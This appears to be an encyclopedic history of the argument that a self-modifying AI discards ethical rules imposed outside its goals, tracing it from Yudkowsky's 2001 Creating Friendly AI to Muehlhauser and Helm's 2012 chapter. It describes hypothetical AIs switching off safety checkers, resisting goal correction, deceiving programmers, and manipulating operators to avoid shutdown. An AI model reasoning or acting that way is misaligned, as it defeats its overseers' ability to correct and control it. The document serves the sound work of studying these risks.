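# The self-modification objection to machine ethics, from Creating Friendly AI (2001) to Muehlhauser and Helm (2012)

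## The objection, and the two groups that argued over it

The self-modification objection holds that an artificial intelligence able to change its own code will remove or get around ethical rules that are not part of its goals, because those rules keep it from achieving the goals. Writers at or close to the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument between 2001 and 2012. By the end of that period they were directing it at machine ethics, the academic field that studies how to make machines follow ethical principles.

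Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) presented the version of the objection that machine ethicists later answered, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They imagine a machine that is far better than people at achieving its goals, whatever they are, and designers who add rules "outside of" those goals. They argue that the machine would treat the rules as obstacles. It could delete the section of its source code that contains them or build new machines that lack them.

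### A parcel robot and its rule-checker

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a town. Its planning program predicts the results of each available action and picks the one with the highest expected number of deliveries. To prevent accidents, the designers add a second program that checks each chosen action and blocks any that would bring the robot within a metre of a pedestrian. With this checker running, the robot delivers 80 parcels a day. Without it, the robot would deliver 100 but would sometimes knock someone down.

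An AI's goal system is the part that determines which outcomes it tries to bring about. Here the goal system is based on a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, in this case the count of parcels. The checker is an ethical module, a separate part of the system that vetoes actions on ethical grounds. The one-metre rule is an external constraint, meaning it limits what the robot may do but the utility function doesn't count it. Injuring a pedestrian therefore lowers the robot's score only if the accident delays a parcel.

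This works as long as nothing the robot can do affects the checker. Suppose the designers let the robot rewrite its own software so that it can improve its route-finding. This ability, called self-modification, gives the planner new possible actions, including switching off the checker. The planner scores this action like any other. It predicts 100 parcels a day with the checker off and 80 with it on, so it chooses to switch the checker off.

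The designers could forbid edits to the checker. The planner would then search the remaining actions, such as ordering a second robot that has no checker or persuading a technician that the checker is faulty. Each new prohibition rules out one action but leaves the planner with the same incentive to gain the 20 extra parcels. As Muehlhauser and Helm put it, people would have to out-think the machine for the rules to hold.

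The same reasoning applies beyond the parcel example. An agent has a present utility function U and a full set of possible actions A, and the checker permits only a subset B. The best expected value of U over A is at least as high as the best over B, and it is higher whenever the checker blocks the best action. Lifting a constraint therefore either helps or makes no difference, as measured by U.

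The objection holds only if lifting the constraint takes little effort and nobody responds to it. If the staff inspect the checker every evening and scrap any robot that has tampered with it, tampering leads to very few deliveries, and the planner will leave the checker alone. The planner's predictions also have to be good, because a checker that catches the planner's blunders saves parcels, and an accurate planner would take that into account. So the objection has little force against a weak machine under close supervision. It gains force as the machine gets better at predicting, hiding what it has done and resisting people who try to stop it.

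Suppose the planner instead considers replacing the parcel count with a utility function that counts only pedestrians kept safe. A robot with that function would probably stay in its garage. The planner judges the edit by its current function, so it predicts roughly no deliveries and rejects it. This is an example of goal preservation, an agent's tendency to protect its current goals from change because changed goals would serve the current ones badly. In the notation above, a robot with some other function V will choose whatever is best by V, and that choice can score no higher by U than the choice that is best by U.

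The first claim is that the AI removes constraints outside its goals, and the second is that it protects the goals themselves. The two are consistent, even though the robot rewrites itself in one case and refuses to in the other. In both cases the planner compares how many parcels would result, because it judges every proposed change by its present goals, including changes to those goals.

What happens to an ethical rule in a self-modifying AI depends on whether the AI's goal system gives weight to what the rule protects. Someone who knows only that the AI can rewrite any part of itself may wrongly conclude that no value could last in it. Knowing only that the AI protects its goals may lead to the opposite mistake of thinking that a rule is safe wherever it is installed in the machine.

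Suppose instead that the utility function includes the concern for pedestrians, with each injury counting as a loss of 1,000 parcels, and that a robot without the checker has a 5% chance of injuring someone on any given day. Switching off the checker now has an expected value of 100 − (0.05 × 1,000) = 50, against 80 for leaving it on, so the planner keeps it on. The planner would also reject an edit that deleted the penalty for injuries, because the resulting robot would do worse by the planner's present utility function.

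Yudkowsky (2001) gives terms for this difference in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A supergoal has value in itself, while a subgoal has value only because the mind predicts it will lead to something else of value. For the first robot, the checker serves no goal. For the second, running the checker is a subgoal, which the robot would drop if it found a better way to avoid collisions.

The second robot could still be unsafe, because if its designers define "injury" badly, it will preserve the bad definition. Muehlhauser and Helm think rules written into the goals would fare no better than rules outside them, because words like "harm" and "humans" are so hard to specify. This problem is separate from the self-modification objection, though the two appear side by side in their chapter.

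Both claims also assume a machine whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs, as the parcel robot's does. Muehlhauser and Helm say in a footnote that by "goal system" they mean that of a future machine with this design, not that of today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximise a reward signal. Such an agent might seize control of the signal itself.

### Precursors before 2001

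The most familiar rules for machines are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two. *FAI FAQ draft*, a history of the Friendly AI idea on the forum LessWrong, points out that Asimov used his stories to show how such rules go wrong. But the faults that Muehlhauser and Helm connect with the stories occur while the rules are still in force, without the robot having removed any of them. Two rules conflict, no rule covers the case, or every available action, including inaction, harms somebody.

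The idea of a machine that outgrows its makers' control comes mostly from the statistician I. J. Good. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the core of his 1965 argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He declined to speculate about the designs of the later machines, asking in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is important to the self-modification objection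 because a rule in the first machine binds its successors only if the first machine builds it into them.

Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (posted as lukeprog, 2012) includes two other passages in which Good came closer to the objection. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which puts the safeguard in the goals. In 1970 he considered the suggestion that people could simply be ready to cut the power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation". An off switch is a kind of external constraint, and Good's machine avoids it by influencing the people in charge, without changing any code.

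In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1984) warns that people who let a servant, programmed or otherwise, choose the means may discover too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. He reserves the phrase "ultimate risk" for goal-achieving programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful. "The slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such programs to put their goals ahead of ours. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the warning at length in their fourth footnote and call it an early discussion of their subject. That description fits their wider thesis that human goals are hard to specify, but Minsky is worried in this passage about goals that designers get wrong. He does not discuss a sound rule that the program later removes.

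Vinge, a mathematician as well as a novelist, did discuss rules in his 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or constraining them with rules. Vinge argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment in which masters who think a million times more slowly than you do have locked you in your house. Over some years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

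Vinge, citing Asimov's Laws, made a different case against built-in rules. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than versions without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. People would abandon the rules by choosing to build and use machines without them, though a constrained machine might keep its rules for good. Vinge and the later objectors agree that a safety rule reduces performance, but they disagree about who would abandon the rule as a result. An agreement among developers could in principle address Vinge's problem, but it would not stop a machine from editing its own code.

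### The Singularity Institute and machine ethics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, at first to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By the institute's own account, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, after Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations had agreed to end the confusion between their names (MIRI, 2013).

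The Institute had in mind what Yudkowsky called a seed AI. An early announcement, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, defines this as AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Self-modification was therefore central to the design, whereas the parcel robot's designers added it later as a convenience. The Institute hoped for Friendly AI, its term for AI that benefits people and continues to do so as it improves itself. Another *FAI FAQ draft*, titled "What is Friendly AI?", lists among the requirements that the AI's goals reliably survive self-improvement.

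Yudkowsky asked designers to plan for an AI that goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours, controls its own advanced nanotechnology, and can freely alter its goal system. He called these assumptions "conservative" in the engineer's sense, as when a bridge builder plans for more and heavier traffic than anyone expects. He also thought such a very rapid rise was the most likely course of events.

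Machine ethics developed in universities and dealt with much simpler machines. Researchers had worked on the subject since the 1990s under names such as "artificial morality". The field began to organise in the autumn of 2005, when Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired a symposium on machine ethics for AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. Michael Anderson is a computer scientist and Susan Leigh Anderson a philosopher, and the meeting drew on both disciplines. The Andersons' report on it, *The status of machine ethics* (2007), describes a newly emerging field whose ultimate goal is to create an ethical machine. The papers listed by AAAI (2005) include one on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism and one on Asimov's Three Laws.

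The introduction to Anderson and Anderson's later collection, *Machine Ethics*, distinguishes the field from ethics for people who use machines. The field aims to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas they meet, so that they can make ethical decisions themselves. The typical machine was a program that advises on a medical dilemma or a robot that helps to look after a patient. Such a machine has a narrow job and does not redesign itself, and people can inspect it, correct it and switch it off. It mostly does not meet the conditions under which the parcel robot discards its checker, so a researcher building one in 2005 had no practical reason to worry that it would delete its principles.

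In 2005, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard submitted a paper on the ethics and politics of super-intelligent machines to the symposium. The organisers rejected it but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that nearly all the papers on implementation expressed ethics in logic. He argued that in a truly intelligent mind, logic grows out of learning, so ethical rules stated directly as logic are "liable to be overridden" by the model of the world that the mind learns from experience. His conclusion resembles the self-modification objection, but in his account what the machine learns comes to outweigh the rules, whereas in the objection the machine compares its prospects with and without the rules and then deletes them. His remedy was to put ethics into the values that reinforce the machine's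 learning, which again moves ethics closer to what drives the machine.

For some years the two literatures had little contact. The LessWrong history in *FAI FAQ draft* describes machine ethics as work on "less powerful machines" and says that Friendly AI researchers did not regularly cite it. A comment under the draft suggested this was because Friendly AI researchers wanted ethics to be a dynamic part of the AI system, whereas machine ethics was mostly about attaching a separate module to an AI that already worked and was not Friendly. That description fits the parcel robot and its checker exactly, but it fits the Andersons' stated aim less well, since a machine that reaches its decisions through ethical principles need not have a separate checker.

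## 2001: why Creating Friendly AI rejected rules imposed from outside

In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), Yudkowsky opened a first version of *Creating Friendly AI* to comments on 18 April, and version 1.0 followed on 15 June. Most of its 270-odd pages describe how to build an AI that wants to benefit people. But Yudkowsky also argues at length against what he calls the usual proposal, which is to load the AI with inhibitions from outside. The argument runs through several chapters. Its steps, in order, are these:

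1. Designers should plan for an AI that they cannot restrain by force.
2. Its safety therefore cannot depend on the AI being too dim to get round a rule, or on its believing something false.
3. A seed AI can read and rewrite all of its own code, including any rule and any code that guards the rule.
4. As the AI rewrites itself over and over, a feature lasts only if the AI's picture of itself includes that feature and its goals supply a reason to keep it.
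5. A rule that programmers impose without such a reason may hold in a young AI, but a mature one will drop it.
6. Further rules to guard the first one have the same weakness.
7. Safety therefore has to come from what the AI wants. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

### Planning for an AI that nobody can overpower

The first step is one of the "conservative" assumptions that Yudkowsky asks designers to make about a future AI's power. He wants them to assume that nobody will be able to shut down a first version that goes wrong, and that the AI will not need people's cooperation to survive, although a cautious forecaster would expect the opposite. They should also assume that the AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried, so inspecting it would not settle whether it was safe.

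Yudkowsky's reason is the size of the stakes. A faulty AI in charge of traffic could endanger a few million drivers and pedestrians, while one with advanced nanotechnology could endanger everybody, about six billion people in 2001. By arithmetic alone, a 0.1% chance of the larger disaster is about as bad as the certainty of the smaller one. He doesn't follow such arithmetic strictly, but he thinks it shows that designers should consider the stakes when choosing which scenarios to prepare for.

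This rules out a safeguard that works only because the AI hasn't yet thought of a way around it. Yudkowsky allows that such safeguards might do very well for a while, but he thinks they fail "utterly" in the long term, as the AI becomes more intelligent and better informed.

A planning assumption can't show that constraints will fail on any particular machine, and somebody who expects AI to improve slowly may reasonably rely on them for years. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and then chief technology officer of Webmind, seems to have held roughly this view. Before *Creating Friendly AI* came out, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: "friendly AI" research* that Goertzel was thinking of an AI that gains intelligence slowly and still works within the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely or, failing that, that it made sense to overdesign for one. The second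 point matters more to the argument about rules, because it requires agreement only about how to prepare.

### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky attributes the idea of controlling an AI with rules to what he calls the adversarial attitude, the habit of treating an AI as a person who might rebel. People imagine a slave and look for ways to keep it enslaved, or they imagine an ally and worry about betrayal.

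He attributes the habit to evolution. Our ancestors lived in tribes where politics largely decided who got food and mates, so they evolved emotions for noticing exploitation, resenting low status and overthrowing the chief. Yudkowsky argues that these emotions depend on complicated machinery in the brain, which would not appear in source code by accident. An AI whose goals have gone wrong might still exterminate humanity, but it wouldn't do so out of long-hidden resentment.

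The same habit shapes how people imagine giving an AI orders. In stories about djinns and pacts with the Devil, the servant has its own wishes and interprets orders to suit them, so someone who asks for long life is turned into a tortoise. The natural defence against such a servant is to close every loophole, and Yudkowsky thinks this is why people find Asimov's Laws so appealing. A rule that no AI may kill a human under any circumstances leaves a hostile servant nothing to exploit.

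Yudkowsky replies that nobody needs such a rule for their own intentions. When you decide to cross the street, you don't worry that you will interpret "crossing" as paving the street over, because the mind that formed the plan also interprets it. He wants designers to reproduce in the AI whatever led them to make a wish, instead of turning the wish into an order. An AI built this way has no hostile motive that rules would need to restrain. If it has acquired one, the designers already failed when its goals changed. He complains of people "layering safeguards on safeguards" against events that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong.

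This is convincing against the fear of a resentful machine, but it doesn't address an indifferent one. The parcel robot has no feelings about its designers and still switches off its checker. One of Yudkowsky's own examples is an AI whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and which converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. He answers that giving an AI such a goal would be "sheer gibbering stupidity", because the programmers want the proof only as a means to other things and have left those other things out. That may be good advice to designers, but it doesn't show that a rule against killing people would be useless in an AI whose designers had ignored the advice. To show that, he needs the part of his argument about self-modification.

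### What happens to a part that the AI did not choose

Yudkowsky writes that "you cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." A mature seed AI can run any instruction and change any byte of memory it can see, so he infers that its beliefs about its design and the design itself become, in a sense, interchangeable. If it concludes that a piece of code should be different, it can make the change.

He uses a sorting algorithm to illustrate which features survive in such a system. Suppose a programmer gives the AI a faster way of sorting lists. If somebody later swaps in a slower one, the AI will switch back as soon as it notices. If somebody also deletes its memory of the faster method, the AI will eventually reinvent it, because sorting quickly serves its goals. Such a feature is "self-produced", whether the programmer or the AI thought of it first.

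Suppose the programmer writes code that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore any evidence to the contrary. A young AI will believe it. Once the AI can examine its own beliefs and their origins, it will find that this one doesn't fit with anything else it knows, and correct it. Nothing would lead the AI to produce the belief again. Yudkowsky thinks the same would happen to an imposed rule. He writes that the AI will junk a feature "as dead code" unless the feature is justified under the AI's current goals.

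Yudkowsky argues that the kind of self-modifying AI he has in mind treats a line of its code as evidence that a programmer once thought the line was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into the source will therefore work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the console would have worked too. This is his reply to the possible objection that code, unlike advice, simply runs. He admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because the goal system that judges the code is itself made of code. He concludes that the goal system as a whole has to survive its own judgement.

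Yudkowsky also dismisses safeguards built into the machine's physical basis. In Asimov's 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", removing the First Law would make a robot's "positronic" brain completely unstable. Yudkowsky calls this a "pipe dream". He argues that an AI's thoughts are at least as free as sentences in a language, and no human language makes it hard to form an unfriendly sentence. In a later chapter he adds, without arguing the point, that Asimov Laws are impossible in ordinary AIs as well. In his FAQ he denies that Friendliness is a set of commands laid over the AI's "own desires", and in his list of recommended fiction he calls a mind under that kind of control "Asimov-coerced".

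Programmers who impose a rule anyway end up in what Yudkowsky calls the Adversarial Swamp. They need a second inhibition to protect the first, a third to protect the second, and more to stop the AI's thinking whenever it takes a new philosophical turn. They have to worry about every gain in its intelligence and soon have a reason to keep it stupid, which defeats the purpose of building a seed AI.

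The one working program Creating Friendly AI discusses at this point is Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb, scored their worth and could alter its own code. One new rule's score rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat's team found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat saw that rules with full access to the code could also alter any safeguard against such tricks, so the team kept a small part of the program that the rest could not modify.

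Yudkowsky says that Eurisko's barrier worked, and he expects that sealing off the goal system would probably work in the early stages of any AI. For later stages, he proposes giving the AI the prohibition as a belief that careless edits to its goal system are very likely to have bad results. The AI could then relax the ban as it learned to predict what particular edits would do. Eurisko is good evidence that a self-modifying program may interfere with the part that evaluates it. But its barrier is the only one in the discussion, and it held, so Yudkowsky's conclusion that barriers would eventually fail in more capable systems rests on reasoning alone.

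### Unity of will, and safeguards by consent

If imposed rules don't last, any lasting safeguard needs the AI's agreement. Yudkowsky argues that a Friendly AI would accept substantial safeguards, including limits on its own power, even though few people would agree to something that might disable them.

Yudkowsky thinks the obstacle to agreement is words such as "I" and "my", whose reference changes with the speaker. If John Doe says his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, Sally Smith hears a recommendation to look out for Sally Smith. But two people judging whether a third is trustworthy can expect to reach much the same answer. An AI need not have the bias towards itself that humans evolved. A Friendly AI that would recommend safeguards for another new, untested machine should therefore recommend them for itself, as long as its programmers also stop thinking of it as an opponent. Yudkowsky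 uses "unity of will" to mean the agreement that results when both sides drop the speaker's point of view.

The AI might consent to a safeguard because it expects the safeguard to do more good than harm. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a later version of itself will develop harmful goals. A proposed safeguard would reduce the good a sound version could do by 2 units and would prevent 100 units of harm by a faulty one. The safeguard's expected value is (0.10 × 100) − (0.90 × 2) = 8.2, so an AI that cares about the total, and has no special attachment to its own freedom of action, will want it.

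Yudkowsky's main example is a recorder that writes the AI's thoughts, in a form people can read, to storage that the AI cannot alter. The recorder would log any intention to deceive the programmers before the AI could act on it. The present AI has reason to want a device that its future self can't defeat, because that future self may have gone wrong. Since the AI's own goals support keeping the recorder, it isn't an external constraint like the parcel robot's checker, even though it is physically separate from the AI. An AI that fully understood these reasons would rebuild the recorder if somebody removed it.

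Consent doesn't remove the need for barriers altogether. The AI agrees to the recorder while it is Friendly, but the recorder must still work after the AI has stopped being Friendly, and by then it is an obstacle to what the AI wants. Yudkowsky says that such an AI might try to hide its condition from the programmers. The recorder can help only while the AI can't tamper with it and the programmers can act on what they read. This is consistent with the rest of the document, because he mostly has young AIs in mind, but it means that for a time he too relies on a machine being unable to get past a barrier.

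### The rules he accepted

Yudkowsky still saw uses for rules. He used the term "injunction" for a planning rule that an AI follows with little regard to the details of the case. People follow similar rules, such as leaving early for the airport. This usually wastes half an hour, but missing the plane is bad enough to make the policy worthwhile. An AI could use injunctions to save computing time, or when the consequences of an action are too complicated to work out. Programmers could also supply one to mark an action as harmful before a young AI can understand why.

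For people, an unconditional vow has a psychological force that a conditional one lacks, which is why a dieter does better with "never" than with "hardly ever". Yudkowsky warns designers not to expect the same from a machine. Making an AI's injunction unconditional makes it less sensitive to context and "not one bit stronger". The AI has no craving to overcome, so the rule serves only as information about an action's consequences.

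Ethical injunctions come closest to ordinary moral rules. They allow no exceptions, because an AI that breaks one is more likely to be mistaken than right. Yudkowsky's leading example is that the AI must never try to hide its actions or state of mind from its programmers. He defends this rule by asking what we can infer about an AI that has concluded it ought to deceive them.

Suppose there are 1,000 young AIs, of which 20 have developed a serious fault, and 15 of the faulty ones decide to hide something. Of the 980 sound ones, 5 decide to hide something for a good reason, perhaps because a programmer is about to make a terrible mistake. Of the 20 AIs that conclude they should hide something, 15 are wrong, but the reasoning may look the same to all of them. An AI that knows these figures has grounds to distrust that conclusion whenever it reaches it, and to decide in advance not to act on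 it.

The parcel robot's checker overrules a planner whose calculations are correct. An ethical injunction instead gives an unreliable planner information about how often its calculations go wrong, and the AI achieves its own goals better on average by obeying. Because the AI obeys on the basis of a belief, that belief has to be true. If programmers supported an injunction with a convenient falsehood, the AI would reject it on finding the error, as it would reject the belief that the sky is green.

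It also follows that the AI should outgrow the rule. Yudkowsky can easily imagine wanting an AI far more intelligent than humans to conceal something from him. But a young AI that decides it has reached that stage has probably developed a fault, much like a person who claims to be too altruistic for power to corrupt. He suggests writing in an exception for superhuman intelligence plus a healthy margin of error. He thinks this is "probably safe", since an AI would not overrate itself merely because a rule was inconvenient. The exception's safety depends heavily on that claim about machine psychology. He also concedes that an AI that is no longer Friendly may ignore its injunctions, and that one Friendly enough to follow them may not need them. The injunctions mainly let the programmers and the AI prepare together for a failure that has not happened yet.

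### How much of the later objection was already there

Much of the 2012 argument had already been made by 2001, including the claim that rules won't last unless the AI's goals support them. The main part missing was an incentive to remove the rules. The AI in *Creating Friendly AI* removes a rule because it examines the rule and finds nothing to support it, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm's machine does so because the rule interferes with its goals.

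The 2001 and 2012 arguments can lead to different conclusions. If the parcel robot's checker never blocks a useful action and takes no noticeable computing time, the 2012 argument implies that the robot has nothing to gain by deleting it and will keep it. The 2001 argument implies that the checker is dead code, which a mature seed AI will remove when it tidies up. That conclusion needs an extra premise about how the AI maintains itself, since having a goal doesn't by itself require a machine to remove things that do the goal no harm. Yudkowsky supplies one in his FAQ, where he says that seed AIs don't like bugs in their code. The 2012 argument doesn't need this premise, so it is stronger wherever a rule does interfere with the AI's goal.

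Yudkowsky also saw the process as partly good news, because an AI that drops unsupported features would drop its programmers' mistakes too. He reassured readers who feared that an unconscious prejudice would get into the source code that a Friendly seed AI could find and remove it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) presented this ability only as a threat.

Yudkowsky did not predict that every AI would delete its rules. He says that imposed features may work in young AIs, and he assumes for safety's sake that AIs cannot be restrained by force. He lists aims that AIs with very different goals would tend to share, including improving themselves and keeping their present goals, but he does not include removing constraints. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro came much closer to including it in 2008. In 2001 Yudkowsky mostly tried to dissuade readers from picturing a struggle between a machine and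 its masters. Machine ethics was not yet an organised field, so his opponents were novelists, film-makers and people who argued about AI on mailing lists.

### Reactions

The April draft already had sections on the adversarial attitude, injunctions and unity of will, but few of the first critics took issue with these ideas. McCullagh (2001) reported on it for *Wired* in *Making HAL Your Pal*, the day after the draft came out, and spent much of the article on the draft's author, who was 21 and had skipped both high school and college. One well-known AI researcher, whom McCullagh does not name, replied to a request for comment with "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code."

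Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, told McCullagh that he was not at all concerned about whether AI would be friendly. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. Halevy did not discuss imposed rules, but his remark suggests that friendliness can wait until the system is intelligent. Yudkowsky's argument, if right, is a reason not to wait too long, because a mature self-modifying AI is most likely to discard whatever programmers add at that stage.

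McCullagh also linked the idea to Asimov, remarking that rules to keep smart computers within limits were nothing new. In an email to McCullagh that day, published as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (2001), Yudkowsky complained that the article had too much about himself and too little about the idea. He wished it had at least included the words "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". He also said the Singularity Institute had never pretended to have any code and was begging for the money to start writing it.

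On a mailing list where the article circulated, Eugene Leitl sided with the researcher who wanted running code. Adrian Tymes (2001), who had once offered to help build part of Yudkowsky's project, took the same side in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*. In January, Leitl had argued that an AI people could control would be good for little more than chores such as sorting rubbish and driving cars, and that a useful one would be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: DiscoveryCh - AI*, did not dispute this, but answered that "uncontrollable" does not mean "unfriendly", since Gandhi and Martin Luther King were altruistic without being docile or controllable.

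Creating Friendly AI also received praise, and version 1.0 opens with endorsements from Goertzel and Eric Drexler. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Drexler had earlier suggested constraining superhuman machines with rules, a suggestion Vinge attacked in 1993. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, filed its notice of the draft under the heading "smart-allies-not-enemies".

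The most detailed early criticism came two years later from Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist whose paper the machine ethics symposium rejected in 2005. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the Institute ignored politics, left programmers or the AI to define key terms such as "good" and "mistaken", and relied on too narrow a model of intelligence. He expected governments and corporations to give the most powerful AIs values that served their own interests, and he wanted regulation to prevent it. He made these objections without defending rules imposed on an AI from outside its goals.

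Hibbard accused the Institute of "controlling the AI's thoughts" in a message that Schoon (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. But Yudkowsky had written that source code "is not thought control", and had spent much of the document arguing that such control could not last. Hibbard wanted to ensure safety through the AI's values and leave its reasoning alone, so the two were closer on the question of rules than either made it sound.

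## 2001 to 2008: Yudkowsky's case that an AI can want to keep its values

If rules imposed from outside don't last, the AI has to want what its programmers want, and the programmers may describe what they want badly. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky shows how goal preservation would then keep them from correcting the mistake. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers try to remove G3. The AI stops them, because its future self will work towards all three of its present supergoals if G3 stays, but only two if G3 is removed.

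The conclusion has exceptions. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has growth as its goal and learns that somebody will destroy it unless it changes that goal. Changing the goal might then be rational, though he adds that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it.

Adding a separate goal of pleasing the programmers doesn't help. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented conversation in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. It refuses to change its goals because that would mean fewer copies. When the programmer gives it the higher goal of making him satisfied with its goal system, it offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. Yudkowsky wants the AI to accept corrections because it regards its goals as possibly mistaken, and he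 proposes three features of the goal system that would make it do so.

### Goals as guesses about something outside the AI

Under what Yudkowsky calls external reference semantics, the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something that exists apart from the description. Similarly, a seed AI could change its stored colour for the sky from blue to green, but it would have to understand that the sky itself stayed the same.

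Yudkowsky contrasts this with two simpler designs. In the first, the AI aims at whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness". It could then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, a failure known as wireheading, or obtaining the sign of success without the success. In the second, the AI aims at the present description itself. It would reject the easy replacement, but it would also resist its programmers' attempts to change the description. An AI that aims at the thing described can avoid both failures. If an action has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the AI gives the action a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly.

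What the programmers say counts as evidence about Friendliness, and Yudkowsky calculates how strong that evidence would be. To apply his figures to the parcel robot, suppose it is 90% confident that its designers would approve of leaving parcels on doorsteps. If they approve, there is an 80% chance that they will say so and a 0.01% chance that they will object by mistake. If they disapprove, there is a 90% chance that they will object.

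In 100,000 such situations, the practice is wrong in 10,000 and right in 90,000. The designers object in 9,000 of the situations where it is wrong and 9 of those where it is right. An objection therefore raises the probability that the practice is wrong from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%. The robot stops leaving parcels on doorsteps because it has learned that this isn't what it was trying to do. If the designers say nothing, its confidence in the practice rises from 90% to about 99%, since they are more likely to comment on mistakes.

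The AI also has a reason to seek correction. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it has a 90% chance of acting on the right version of Friendliness if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so silencing them would cut off information it needs. In the last version of his conversation, the AI remembers having been wrong before and spends a few seconds checking whether the programmer meant the whole universe. An AI without this habit accepts the correction only after it has transformed the American Midwest.

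Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals would not, on its own, achieve any of this. If typed comments just raise and lower the strength of each goal, the AI may come to pursue the comments themselves. The parcel robot would then have reason to get approving messages typed by any available means. To avoid this, the robot must aim at what the designers know and treat their messages only as evidence of it. Goal preservation still applies to that aim. The robot will readily give up its description of good service, but it has no similar reason to give up what it takes the description to be about, so a mistake there would be hard to correct.

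The AI also has less incentive to listen as it grows more certain. This is harmless if its certainty is justified, but an overconfident AI would stop listening too early. Yudkowsky therefore wants programmers to have external reference semantics in place by the time an AI can resist changes to its supergoals.

### The reasons behind the programmers' answers

An AI that learns about Friendliness from its programmers will eventually need to know where they get their ideas of it. Yudkowsky proposes shaper/anchor semantics to meet this need. A shaper is anything that helps produce a person's moral judgements, such as a belief in moral equality or the habit of demanding a reason before treating people differently. The AI learns the shapers along with the judgements, so it can notice when a judgement doesn't follow from them.

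Suppose a programmer says that something is right, and the AI works out that this judgement came from a sound value and a factual mistake. The AI can keep the value, correct the mistake, and arrive at a better judgement. An example from an early chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* fits this pattern. On an imaginary planet, the Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side of the road is safer.

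Suppose Sinister programmers tell a traffic AI to keep cars on the left. The AI learns that they want to save lives, finds that driving on the right would save more, and sends the cars to the right. It has disobeyed the instruction to do what the programmers cared about, but to somebody watching the traffic, this would look like a malfunction. Yudkowsky thinks a young AI's conclusions about shapers might well be useless, or right only by coincidence. He suggests letting it practise drawing them at very low probabilities, so that it learns from being wrong without acting on its guesses.

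Even a small amount of such reasoning gives an AI some independence from its programmers. Yudkowsky describes a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each of several thousand vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. They then say, with a confidence of 0.001%, that vehicle 4,145 should go at 39. The AI will still think 40 more likely, because it has noticed a pattern in the earlier statements. Yudkowsky expects that if two AIs learned the reasons given by two different people, the AIs' moral views would end up closer to each other than the people's are.

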